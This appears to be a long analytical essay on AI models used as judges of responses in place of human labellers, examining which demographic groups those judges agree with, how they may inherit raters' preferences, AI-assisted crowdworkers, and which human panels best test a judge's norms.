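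The judges rated how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite workplace emails were, each on a five-point scale. The human ratings came from data that Orlikowski and colleagues had also used, in which 971 people gave 43,402 ratings of 7,210 texts, or only about six per text. The researchers removed groups with too few people, including Hispanic and non-binary annotators, so the study has no results for them.

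They compared whole distributions because an average can hide a difference. In one example, four men and four women rated the same comment about abortion laws. Both groups had the same average, but the men all rated it at or just below the middle of the scale, while two women found it not offensive at all and another found it very offensive.

Averaged over the three tasks, every judge matched annotators with a college degree better than those with graduate degrees or those with no more than a high-school education. All the base models and most of the instruction-tuned ones matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones. The average gap in match between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. On a five-point scale, these gaps are equivalent to moving 36% and 19% of the probability by one point.

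The sizes of these gaps are unreliable because the dataset often has several White annotators for a text but only one Black annotator. Suppose both groups are evenly split between "not offensive at all" and the next option, and the judge predicts exactly that split. The judge scores 1 when compared with a large number of White annotators, but 0.875 when compared with a single Black annotator, who can give only one rating. This produces a gap of 0.125 even though the groups agree and the judge is right about both.

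Occhipinti and colleagues checked for the effect of the number of annotators by keeping one randomly chosen rating per group for each text. The base models' gaps shrank substantially and a few reversed, so most of their 0.089 gap came from the number of annotators. The instruction-tuned judges' gaps also shrank, but all of these judges remained closer to White annotators than to Black ones. The same held when the researchers counted only how often a judge's top choice was the group's most common rating. The direction of the gap for instruction-tuned judges is therefore fairly well supported, but the drop from 0.089 to 0.047 is not good evidence that instruction tuning halved a bias.

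The researchers also dealt with some of the objections to surveys. The judges' average probabilities followed the pattern of human ratings, and A was also the most common human answer, so the judges were not simply favouring the letter A. But the researchers did not compare these probabilities with judgements the models wrote out in full, so the objection that the two might differ still stands.

Which group a model matches by default depends on the task. On politeness and intimacy, all 12 instruction-tuned judges were closer to White annotators than to Black ones, but on offensiveness only nine were, and the average gap was 0.023. The education result reversed on offensiveness, where nine of the 12 were closest to people with a high-school education or less. Offensiveness is the task most like labelling harm, so a developer who relied on the average across tasks would be wrong about which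 education group the models match on that kind of work.

A tendency to track the average rating could produce some of the racial gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators' average offensiveness rating was 0.052 above the overall mean, and White annotators' was 0.018 below it. A judge that predicted the mean perfectly would be about three times as far from the average Black rating as from the average White one. A majority-White pool would be enough to produce this difference, even if the judge had no particular affinity with White people.

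Comparisons of AI and human feedback would probably not detect a gap like this. If a judge's alignment with Black workers were 0.047 lower than with everyone else, the gap would reduce its overall score by only about 0.004 in a pool that is 9% Black, like Anthropic's early general workers.

### Telling a judge whose view to take

One way to correct a judge that leans towards one group is to tell it to answer as a member of another. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this by adding a line such as "you are White" to the prompt and measuring whether the judge's ratings moved closer to those given by people in that group.

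Prompting the judge to answer as a member of a group improved its match with that group's annotators for ten of the 11 base models, and the average effect was positive for every group. Among the 12 instruction-tuned judges, the prompt helped five, made no difference to two and hurt five. The average effect was near zero, but the match got worse for some groups. Telling an instruction-tuned judge to answer as a Black annotator lowered its match with Black annotators by 0.033, and by 0.074 on offensiveness. The largest loss was 0.087, for Black women on offensiveness.

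If a group's ratings exceed the average, the prompt should raise a judge's ratings by the same amount.

| Group and task | How far the group's ratings differ from the average | How far the prompt moved instruction-tuned judges |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian annotators, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The judges' ratings exaggerated a real difference for Black annotators, showed one for women that was absent from the human ratings, and shifted in the wrong direction for Asian annotators. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the prompt makes the models respond as if the group were easily offended. The Anthropic model had similarly overstated Russians' disapproval of sex outside marriage.

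Naming a group in the prompt tended to raise instruction-tuned judges' offensiveness ratings, whichever group was named. It also tended to raise politeness ratings, which often brought them closer to human ratings because the judges had rated emails as much less polite than people did (0.38 on average, against 0.58). Only five of the 11 group profiles moved politeness ratings in the direction the group actually differed. An improved score after such a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the judge has learned anything about the group.

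The researchers repeated the test with an invented interview in which the judge states its race, age, gender or education. The effect on instruction-tuned judges was negative for all 16 groups, including White people and men. The benefit to majority groups may therefore depend on the original wording, but the harm to Black annotators doesn't.

Among instruction-tuned judges, larger models matched people much better overall, but across all 23 judges, size had almost no relationship with how much naming a group helped. Larger judges may be better at recognising that a comment is rude but no better at predicting who will mind.

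### Legal judgements and content moderation

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked people and models for numbers instead of multiple-choice answers, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat or how many minutes a traffic stop should take. The law often leaves such questions to what is "reasonable". About 250 people recruited through Prolific answered 25 of these questions, and another 250 gave ideal amounts instead. The researchers put the questions about reasonable amounts to 26 models from six companies, 20 times each.

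The models' typical answers were usually within the range of people's answers, but the models varied much less. For example, they almost always said that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice. Some typical answers also differed. The median person thought it reasonable to detain an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, while the median model answer was 90 days.

To compare groups, the researchers treated each set of 25 answers as a vector, with every question rescaled to count equally. They then scored the angle between models' and people's vectors, with 1 meaning that the two point in the same direction. Models were closer to White people than to others (0.702 against 0.686), to graduates than to non-graduates (0.706 against 0.687), to people aged 45 or over than to younger people (0.706 against 0.691), and to men than to women (0.702 against 0.695).

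These differences are small, between a tenth and a quarter of a standard deviation. They are highly significant by the paper's tests, but those tests compare simulated sets of answers drawn repeatedly from the same people. The published statistics imply about 10,000 draws per group. More draws make the result look more certain, but the number of non-White participants is still only roughly 65.

Groups of people differed clearly on only three individual questions. Graduates named higher hourly fees for lawyers, and men named higher interest rates and higher prices for a permit to hold a demonstration. All the model families were closer to graduates on lawyers' fees, and four were closer to men on interest rates. The overall pattern may be real, but Patel and colleagues present it as preliminary, and a few questions about money could account for much of it.

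The evidence from content moderation is weaker. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) tested four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on four collections of possibly harmful posts. For cases where a model chose a label that no human annotator had chosen, they measured how far the model's probabilities were from the human labels. They summarised these distances in three numbers per model, did the same for each annotator, and checked which annotators' numbers were most similar to the models'.

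Only one of the collections had a balanced mix of annotators. If a model were equally close to every group, about 25% of each group would be in the quarter of annotators closest to it. Lai and colleagues used model profiles from the other three collections and found that only about 21 or 22% of men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa were in that quarter, compared with about 29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The figures were almost the same for every model, which suggests that the bias comes from the text all the models first trained on.

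The Sub-Saharan African group included 169 young men, so 21 or 22% is about 36 of them, when 42 would be expected. Chance could easily produce a shortfall of six in a sample that size. The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every comparison uses the same annotators and reduces each model to three numbers. When Lai and colleagues built the profiles from the balanced collection, the pattern varied by model, and 27% of the same young men were in the closest quarter for one of the Llama models.

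### Where the findings agree and conflict

The table lists the groups that models matched best. A dash means the study either did not cover the trait or did not identify a best-matched group in its main results.

| Models | Education | Race | Age | Gender | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models on OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues | Less educated | — | Poor match with 65 and over | — | — |
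| OpenAI's feedback-trained models on OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues | Well educated | — | Poor match with 65 and over | — | — |
| One Anthropic model, Durmus and colleagues | — | — | — | — | US, Canada, Australia, parts of Europe and South America |
| Seven reward models, Elle | Less educated, but rankings vary by model | Rankings vary by model | Rankings similar across models | — | US South |
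| Instruction-tuned judges, Occhipinti and colleagues | College degree overall, high school or less on offensiveness | White rather than Black | Mostly the youngest | No clear difference | — |
| 26 models on legal questions, Patel and colleagues | College degree or more | White | 45 and over | Men, by a small margin | — |
| Four small models on moderation, Lai and colleagues | — | — | 30 to 50, among women from Oceania | Varies with age and region | Oceania, with Sub-Saharan Africa furthest away |

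The findings agree most on race and education. Instruction-tuned models used as judges and the models that answered legal questions both came closest to White people and to people with degrees, in studies with different participants, tasks and response formats. OpenAI's feedback-trained models also came closest to well-educated people.

The exceptions on education are base models and reward models. Both may spread their answers more evenly, which would make them match groups whose members disagree better. People with less schooling may hold more varied views on politics and society, the topics these models were asked about. The reversal on offensiveness can't have the same cause, because those judges gave sharply concentrated answers. Perhaps people with degrees have distinctive standards for rudeness in a Reddit comment that these judges don't share.

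The studies conflict over age partly because they define "older" differently. It means 65 and over in OpinionQA, at most 69 in the study of AI judges, and 45 and over in the legal study, where only about 7% of participants had reached 65. A model could answer legal questions much like a 50-year-old and still answer very differently from widowed people in their eighties. The kind of model also matters. Among the AI judges, base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, while most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

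Results on gender probably conflict because men and women differ little. In the study of AI judges, their average offensiveness ratings differed by only 0.003, so a judge could hardly match one group much better than the other. The legal study found its smallest difference on gender, with men and women clearly disagreeing only about interest rates and permit prices. In the moderation study, the effect of gender can't be separated from the effects of age and region, since the women from Oceania were all aged 30 to 50 and the men from Sub-Saharan Africa were all under 31.

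None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, and all the reward models and judges they used are openly available. Labs that train on AI feedback may use judges with different defaults. Making the same comparison with those judges would require each human rater's individual labels and demographics.

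## When agreement is inherited from earlier human labels

An AI judge can agree with a group of raters because it learned from people like them. Suppose most workers choose response B for the user with the noisy neighbour, and the judge does too. The judge may have learned from a wide range of human writing that people with a problem want practical help. Or its developers may have trained it on thousands of labels from similar workers who preferred advice to refusals. In the second case, its choice mostly repeats those workers' preferences and adds little evidence that anyone else would choose B.

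AI judges are language models that learn from human text, so none is independent of people in general. The narrower issue is whether a judge learned from the same raters who later test it, or from similar people.

### How raters' judgements reach a judge

Preference training is the most direct way for a judge model to inherit agreement with human labelers. A developer who trains an assistant on workers' labels and then uses it as a judge has already trained it to give answers those workers prefer. Constitutional AI used two judges, and only one had this kind of training. For the plain labels, Bai and colleagues used a pretrained model, which had only learned to predict text. For a second set of labels, the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing (known as chain-of-thought), and they used a model that had gone through RLHF for helpfulness because it reasoned better in writing.

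The pretrained judge had no preference training, so it can't have learned the workers' tastes that way. The helpfulness-trained judge had learned from the workers' helpfulness labels but not their harm labels, so it can't have directly copied the harm labels it was replacing. It could still have picked up some of the workers' views on harm, because their instructions for judging helpfulness also covered refusals.

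The results allow a rough check on how much this mattered. The model trained on chain-of-thought labels was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on plain labels. If the workers' preferences learned by the judge had caused the good harmlessness result, the plain-label model should have done much worse. But the two sets of labels also differed in other ways. For example, the judge that reasoned in writing was usually almost certain of its answer, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

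Human preferences also influence the finished model when the judge is a pretrained model. The judge compared responses from a model trained partly on the helpfulness-trained model's writing, and the reward model also used human helpfulness labels. The final raters were therefore evaluating a model shaped by both human preferences and the judge's labels.

Instruction tuning is a less direct way for a model to inherit human judgements. Developers show a model many instructions with good responses, and whoever writes or selects the responses decides what counts as good. Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 models that had been instruction-tuned but had not gone through reinforcement learning. Their judge could still have learned from the example responses what a good summary or a polite refusal looks like. Instruction tuning may also affect whose judgements a model matches. In the study by Occhipinti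 and colleagues, base judges were generally closest to the oldest annotators, while most instruction-tuned judges were closest to the youngest. Knowing that a current model had not gone through reinforcement learning would be weaker assurance that it hadn't been trained on preference labels, since direct preference optimization uses those labels without reinforcement learning.

An AI judge might also have been trained on the human labels. Lee and colleagues used public OpenAI and Anthropic labels from 2020 and 2022, and their judge, PaLM 2, came out in 2023. Its pretraining text could therefore have included the labels, but the dates don't show that it did.

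The judge's scores are evidence that it had not memorised all the labels. With the best prompts, it matched 78% of the labels for summaries, 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness, whereas a model that had memorised them all would have come close to 100%. Partial memorisation is harder to rule out. If a judge would match 70% of labels without memorisation but has memorised a tenth of them, its score rises to 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 100% = 73%. Those three points can be enough to put a judge above the human agreement rate.

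The reward models provide better evidence. The one trained on the Anthropic workers' helpfulness labels predicted those workers' held-out labels 76% of the time, compared with 68% for the one trained on the AI's labels. If PaLM 2 had thoroughly absorbed the workers' preferences, by whatever route, a model trained on its labels should have done nearly as well. PaLM 2's preferences on helpfulness therefore probably didn't closely match this pool's. On harmlessness the gap was only about two points, so inheritance is harder to rule out.

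The last route runs through the people who write the instructions, and a developer can't close it by choosing a different model. Bai and colleagues wrote the principles, supplied worked examples for the judge and told the final raters to prefer explanations to evasions. Some of the 438 comparisons they used to test language models as judges also counted an evasive answer as the worse choice. When the judge and the raters both favour explanations, they may simply be following the same researchers. Suppose that they agree on 85% of pairs with this guidance, and on 70% when the raters get no guidance about evasiveness. Then 15 points of the agreement came from the shared instruction. Bai and colleagues didn't run that comparison. (They did publish the 438 comparisons, so a later judge tested on them may have read the answers.)

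In the Google study, the AI labels took in some information from the human labels through the choice of prompt. For each task, Lee and colleagues used the prompt whose labels agreed best with the human ones. This raised agreement by 1.3 to 2.7 points over the plainest prompt. The largest gain was on harmlessness, where the best prompt included two hand-picked examples with preference labels. The effect is small, but the researchers had tuned the judge towards the human labelers without changing the model.

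### When the raters use AI

Inheritance can also run the other way. If raters ask a chatbot which response is better, or an automated program takes their place, the "human" labels are partly an AI's. Let s be the share of labels that come from AI tools, h the judge's agreement with people's own labels, and m its agreement with the tools' labels. Then

measured agreement = (1 − s) × h + s × m

In an invented example, the judge agrees with people's labels 65% of the time and with the tools' labels 90% of the time. If 30% of the labels come from the tools, measured agreement is 72.5%, which overstates the judge's agreement with people by 7.5 points. If only 1% of the labels come from the tools, it is overstated by 0.25 points.

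The OpenAI and Anthropic labels predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so this problem is unlikely to have affected them much. It could have affected Lee and colleagues' final raters, who probably worked in 2023. Anyone repeating these experiments now has to take it seriously, although its size depends greatly on where the raters come from.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They estimated how many participants had AI help with at least one written answer, using the answers and records of typing and pasting. The share ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk, even though every participant had an approval rating above 98%. When they asked a separate Prolific group not to use AI, they found no sign of it. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers couldn't confirm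 who had used a chatbot. Still, Mechanical Turk, which supplied most of Anthropic's early labels, would now be a poor place to collect them again.

Other researchers have noticed AI-written answers too. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen responses that they thought a language model had written. This counts researchers, not answers, so it says little about the share of AI-written data. (Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey about AI use.)

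Programs that complete whole surveys are a separate problem, and estimates of how common they are conflict. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Their check flagged 11 to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere, and most of these behaved more like old-fashioned scripted bots than like language models. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026) found that the share of participants who failed their AI tests ranged from 6% to 41% across seven platforms. When they tested people in person, 2.4% failed.

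The two studies may be measuring different things. Gordon and colleagues' main check looks for an automated environment, so it wouldn't catch a person who copies a question into a chatbot. Chen and colleagues' tests might catch some of these people, along with online participants who are less careful than people tested in person. Gordon and colleagues' study also has a conflict of interest. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific funded the study, employs two of its authors and built the detection tool. The political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool.

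Low rates in early 2026 may not last. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine combinations of model and browser software complete a survey 40 times each. Three of them ran on the researchers' own computer at no cost beyond the hardware and electricity, and did about as well as commercial agents. No single check reliably caught all nine. Written answers distinguished them from people much better than timing or ratings did, which is a problem for preference labelling, where a rater may only click A or B. Even in written answers, agents can be hard to detect. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing text detectors did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent.

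None of these rates is for preference labels. People may be less inclined to use a chatbot when the task is one click, or more inclined when they must first read two long answers. The closest evidence is testimony from OpenAI contractors. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that several had lost their jobs for using AI. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which relays more of the report, the contractors' work included rating ChatGPT's answers, and one of them said that colleagues used AI "all the time" despite a strict ban. A few anonymous workers can't establish a rate, but their accounts show that a ban in the contract doesn't guarantee human labels.

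### Why a different panel is more informative

Suppose an AI judge agrees with at least 70% of a group's labels. One explanation is that it copies the pool it learned from, and another is that it tracks norms shared much more widely. How far the result should move a reader from one explanation towards the other depends on how strongly each predicted it:

odds of tracking after the result = odds before × P(result if tracking) / P(result if copying)

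The table uses invented probabilities and starts from even odds.

| Who tests the judge | Chance of at least 70% agreement if it copies the pool | Chance if it tracks wider norms | Probability of tracking after this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters like the training pool | 95% | 90% | 49% |
| A panel unlike the training pool | 20% | 80% | 80% |

Both explanations predict high agreement with raters like those in the training pool, so finding it barely changes the probability of either. Collecting more labels from these raters wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimate of the agreement rate more precise, and both explanations predict much the same rate. High agreement with the other panel raises the probability of tracking from 50% to 80%, and agreement below 70% would lower it to 20%.

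The panel has to differ from the pool in its judgements, and a difference in age or nationality doesn't guarantee that. If the panel would have given the same labels as the pool, a judge that copies the pool will match the panel too, and the 20% in the table should be closer to 95%. Researchers can check this by having the panel relabel some of the pool's items. AI use by the panel would also spoil the test, because raters who consult chatbots resembling the judge will tend to agree with it whichever explanation is true.

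Even high agreement with an unlike panel wouldn't settle the matter if few of the pairs differed on anything that the groups dispute.

### If the aim is only to save money

Many developers would say that none of this matters to them, because they want more labels of the kind they already buy and would welcome a judge that learned to produce them from earlier workers. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. For this purpose the developers are right. The judge doesn't need to be independent of the earlier workers, and the proper test is whether it agrees with similar raters on fresh examples.

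However, a judge that copies the labelling pool's preferences will also copy its mistakes. A perfect copy of Anthropic's early harm labellers, for example, would have kept rewarding evasive answers. The judge may also fail on kinds of request that the original workers never saw, and there are no human labels for those requests to reveal the failure.

AI labels don't necessarily add anything once a developer has human ones. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries on both kinds and found no improvement. The resulting model beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% using human labels alone, and the difference could easily be chance.

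A developer who defends the judge as useful because it imitates a particular group of workers can't also cite its agreement with them as evidence that other people share its norms.

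## Which panel a convergence test should use

A panel unlike the labelling pool gives a more informative test, but agreement with different panels would support different claims. Suppose an AI judge prefers response B, the practical advice for the person with the noisy neighbour. If a random sample of British adults agrees, that is evidence about what the British public wants from an assistant. If housing lawyers agree, the advice probably works. People the council has visited about their own noise could judge whether the advice is fair to the neighbour, which the other two panels may know little about.

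### Crowdworkers and contractors

The cheapest panel is made up of the same kind of crowdworkers who supplied the original labels. If they agree with an AI judge on fresh examples, a developer can claim that the judge could take over their work. In a passage Coyne quotes, Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller dataset that they had checked more carefully. But using more workers doesn't correct mistakes they share, or the effect of an instruction they were all given, such as Anthropic's instruction to prefer explanations to evasions.

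Vague instructions can lead labellers to judge outputs by different standards. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a labeller could take this as a request for the company's policy, her own view or her community's standards. If half the labellers answer for the company and half for themselves, their agreement with the judge doesn't measure its agreement with either the company's policy or the labellers' own views.

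Held-out contractors do the same kind of work but gave none of the training labels. Agreement with them would be evidence that the judge hasn't just learned the habits of particular individuals. OpenAI hired a second set of labellers for InstructGPT because of this kind of concern. Even high agreement would be only weak evidence that the judge agrees with people who don't do this work.

### A representative sample of one country

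A nationally representative sample would support the claim that adults in a particular country agree with the judge, including those who would never take a labelling job. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should not be the only people who decide how a model behaves. They also want developers to name the public they have in mind, because it is otherwise easy to assume that one group's values are everyone's. They suggest that people may accept some principles they dislike if everyone had the same chance to propose principles and vote on them.

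"Collective Constitutional AI" recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. The researchers cut the 1,127 proposals to 275 by removing duplicate, irrelevant and offensive statements, then turned those with the broadest support into a constitution. They trained one model with this constitution and an otherwise identical model with the one Anthropic had published for Claude in 2023. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people.

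US workers from Surge AI, rather than the public, judged the finished models, making 500 comparisons for each pair. On helpfulness, an existing Claude model scored 0 Elo points, the model with the public's constitution scored 6.0 (±9.1), and the one with Anthropic's scored 8.0 (±9.2). On harm, the model with the public's constitution scored 0.0 and the one with Anthropic's scored 22.0 (both ±8.9).

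Huang and colleagues label the harm result "harmfulness" in their table and "harmlessness" in the text, then conclude that people found the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more *helpful*. Most likely, the workers judged that model slightly more harmless. Its 22-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of the time, and the researchers call the difference only just statistically significant.

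The Surge workers saw little difference between the two models, but their ratings don't show that either model behaves as the American public wanted. The workers judged helpfulness and harmlessness, while the public's constitution differed in large part by emphasizing impartiality. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the models followed their principles. A closer test would have been to show both models' answers to a new sample of Americans, recruited in the same way as the people who contributed to the public's constitution.

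A comparison with opinion polls would have been a poor substitute. On OpinionQA, the model with the public's constitution matched every political group two or three percentage points less closely than the other model. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. If so, it lost points for the impartiality the public had asked for.

Researchers can make a sample representative only on traits they can measure. Huang and colleagues couldn't balance their sample by race because their survey company's tools didn't allow it, and they screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. More seriously, even a perfectly representative sample can give almost no influence to the people with the most at stake. If 1% of the population uses a wheelchair, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten wheelchair users, and their ratings of an answer about step-free routes will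 barely change the average. PRISM's simulations showed the same problem.

### People from many countries

AI companies sell the same models around the world, so a multi-country panel could support the broader claim that people in different societies accept the judge's norms. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. The company ran it on the grounds that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

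Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably want different things, and ranked four responses to each. The researchers had a model write three of the four to express different views. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave. On average, participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time.

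Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The gaps were mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. If a fifth of the comparisons concerned such topics, and people agreed with the ranker on only 60% of those and 85% of the rest, average agreement would still be 80%.

Some of the ranker's agreement with people may also come from its earlier training. OpenAI told it only to apply the Spec, but acknowledges that earlier training on human preference data probably influenced how it did so. The Spec leaves room for interpretation. For example, different readers could rank the same four responses differently under the instruction to generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. If, say, the same model agreed with people 77% of the time without seeing the Spec, the Spec would account for only three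 points of the agreement, and the study would mostly have shown that GPT-5 Thinking ranks answers much as people do. Running the ranker once without the Spec would test this.

All participants had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. In Chile or Japan, that requirement probably excludes most of the population, and the people left are likely to be better educated and more familiar with English-language media. About a third of the participants lived in the US, leaving an average of fewer than 40 for each other country. OpenAI lists the small sample, the selection by language and its own choice of prompts among the study's limitations.

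In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, the philosophers González Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue that a panel representing the whole world is hardly feasible, because nobody knows enough about every population. Even with that knowledge, researchers would have to decide how much weight to give each country. People in India and China would make up about a third of the panel if countries were weighted by population, while equal weighting would count one Icelander as much as several thousand Indians.

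A follow-up tested whether the study's results held for other people. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, released the criteria behind participants' choices. For each prompt, participants had rated criteria for what a good answer should do or avoid from −10 to 10, and could add their own. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, for example, the criteria included citing real trials and giving arguments on both sides. The researchers scored each answer by how many criteria it met, giving more weight to criteria with stronger ratings.

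They then asked 685 of the original participants and 297 new people, from 31 countries, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Both groups preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, so the criteria didn't apply only to the people who had written and rated them. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings for each prompt, the scores ordered about 75% of the pairs correctly, which means they matched the group's combined rankings considerably better than individuals' rankings.

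### People who use the model

Agreement with a panel of actual users would support the claim that a company's customers like the answers its AI judge rates highly. Users know what they wanted from a request, and they find out whether the answer helped. González Barman and colleagues note that ChatGPT users in 193 countries can rate its answers, so the feedback is far more varied than InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors could give.

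However, users decide for themselves whether to leave ratings. The philosophers expect users to be younger and better educated than the general public, partly because the cost of paid versions excludes some people. Those who rate answers may be unusual even among users. Suppose that 70% of users prefer response B, but those who prefer A are three times as likely to leave a rating. Only 44% of the ratings will then favour B. Collecting more ratings in the same way wouldn't correct this, but inviting a random sample of users to rate answers would help.

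Users may also reward answers that serve them badly. González Barman and colleagues warn that raters can favour a simple but misleading answer over an accurate one, or an invented answer over an admission of ignorance. Users may also reward answers that harm people who don't get to rate them. For example, a user who wants revenge on a neighbour may give a thumbs-up to the suggestion of drumming at six in the morning.

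### The people an error would hurt

People at risk from a bad answer may notice harm that a representative sample would miss. González Barman and colleagues compare this to primatology, where explanations of social hierarchies long focused on males, until more women entered the field and recognised the active role of females. If an AI judge agreed with a panel of people at risk, that would support the claim that it recognises harm to a group as the group's members see it.

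*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, tried this with 44 people from four groups that have been marginalised in the US: women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Participants met in sessions of four to six to discuss chatbot conversations that might be inappropriate towards people like them.

In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about PhD scholarships. The chatbot says the user is likely to be eligible, but after learning that they have worked as a software engineer for five years, it replies that they no longer count as underprivileged. One participant worried that such an answer could discourage someone who would struggle to pay for a PhD. A rater looking for insults or dangerous instructions would probably find nothing wrong with the answer.

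The researchers turned participants' comments into 38 rules and compared them with published rules for Claude, DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They classified 21% of the participants' rules as concerning impartiality, compared with 4% for Sparrow and none for Claude or Llama 2. Avoiding harm accounted for 11% of the participants' rules, compared with 31% for Claude, 38% for Sparrow and 73% for Llama 2. These percentages don't measure how much people cared about each rule. The researchers also chose the conversations, and examples involving prejudice are likely to prompt comments about impartiality.

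Still, the representative American sample also stressed impartiality, and OpenAI's international participants largely agreed with the Model Spec on objectivity. Because the three panels were recruited so differently, their agreement is better evidence of a widely shared norm than any one panel's view. But they may not agree on what the norm requires. When a user in the OpenAI study asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary unless asked and another was to include relevant Islamic context, either of which someone could defend as impartial.

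The main objection to this kind of panel is that knowing how an answer hurts you doesn't give you the final say over everyone else's interests. The groups may also disagree with each other, and Bergman and colleagues accept that people don't always hold the most ethical preferences. A handful of people also can't speak for a large group. In the Bergman study, twelve women represented all American women, though the researchers intended to gather detailed insight, not to conduct a poll.

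### Experts

If a model recommends a dose of medicine, one good pharmacist's agreement is better evidence that the dose is right than the agreement of a thousand members of the public. Coyne thinks developers should choose raters for their expertise, and may leave out people who lack it, when an answer is right or wrong regardless of what anyone believes. Agreement with experts would support the claim that the AI judge meets the standards of their profession.

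Experts disagree as well. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a misinformation study in which three professional fact-checkers all agreed on only half of the web pages they assessed. Experts can also apply standards that the public doesn't share, as Google's trust and safety experts may have done in DICES-350. If the question is whether the public finds an answer offensive, the experts' training is little reason to prefer their judgment.

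The best argument for consulting ethicists and human rights experts is that they may notice when a popular rule violates someone's rights or contradicts another rule. Bergman and colleagues had experts check the rules from their discussions against legal and human rights standards, and the experts found some conflicts. The researchers say deferring to experts may be a necessary corrective in such cases.

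But ethicists have no equivalent of a correct dose to check each other's answers against, so the choice of ethicists may largely determine the result. Some also work for the companies whose models they would judge. An early Anthropic paper adopted "helpful, honest, and harmless" as criteria because they were simple and memorable and seemed to capture most of "what we want" from an aligned AI. *Desired behaviors*, which discusses the role of philosophers at Anthropic and DeepMind, criticises this justification as circular. Ethicists who already accept those criteria would tend to agree with a judge trained on them, whether or not the criteria are good.

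### A public that deliberates first

People often rate answers about matters they have barely considered. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes ten projects that tested ways of involving the public in AI policy. Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. If the AI judge agrees with a panel that discussed an issue before rating answers, that could support the claim that the judge agrees with what people think on reflection.

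Advocates of deliberation say it helps people understand their own preferences and learn from others. It may also reveal agreement between groups that normally oppose each other. One of the ten teams worked with American participants to develop policy guidelines, including some on vaccine information. Each guideline had more than 72% support across Democrats, independents and Republicans.

However, a panel becomes less like the public it came from as it learns more. If discussion raises agreement with the judge from 60% to 80%, the higher figure describes what other people might think if they went through the same process. It may also depend on who led the discussion and chose the material. Deliberation also doesn't correct for bias in who takes part. Some of the teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more enthusiastic about how models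 behaved.

Using AI to run the discussion adds another risk. According to OpenAI, nearly all the projects used AI in some way, such as for chat interfaces or combining people's contributions. If a chatbot resembling the judge explains an issue to the panel, it may persuade people to share the judge's view before they rate anything. Researchers could limit this by keeping such models out of the discussion. They could also collect ratings before and after the discussion, as Bergman and colleagues did, to see how much people changed their minds.

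### When developers may overrule the panel

If a panel disagrees with the judge, developers might conclude that either one is wrong. In Coyne's account, how they may respond depends on which of his three roles the raters have. If raters only extend the developers' judgement, developers may freely correct them. If raters provide evidence, developers may reject their verdict when they have stronger evidence against it, but it would be irrational to ignore it because they dislike it. If raters have authority, their decision gives developers a reason to comply even when they think it is mistaken, much as a jury's verdict does.

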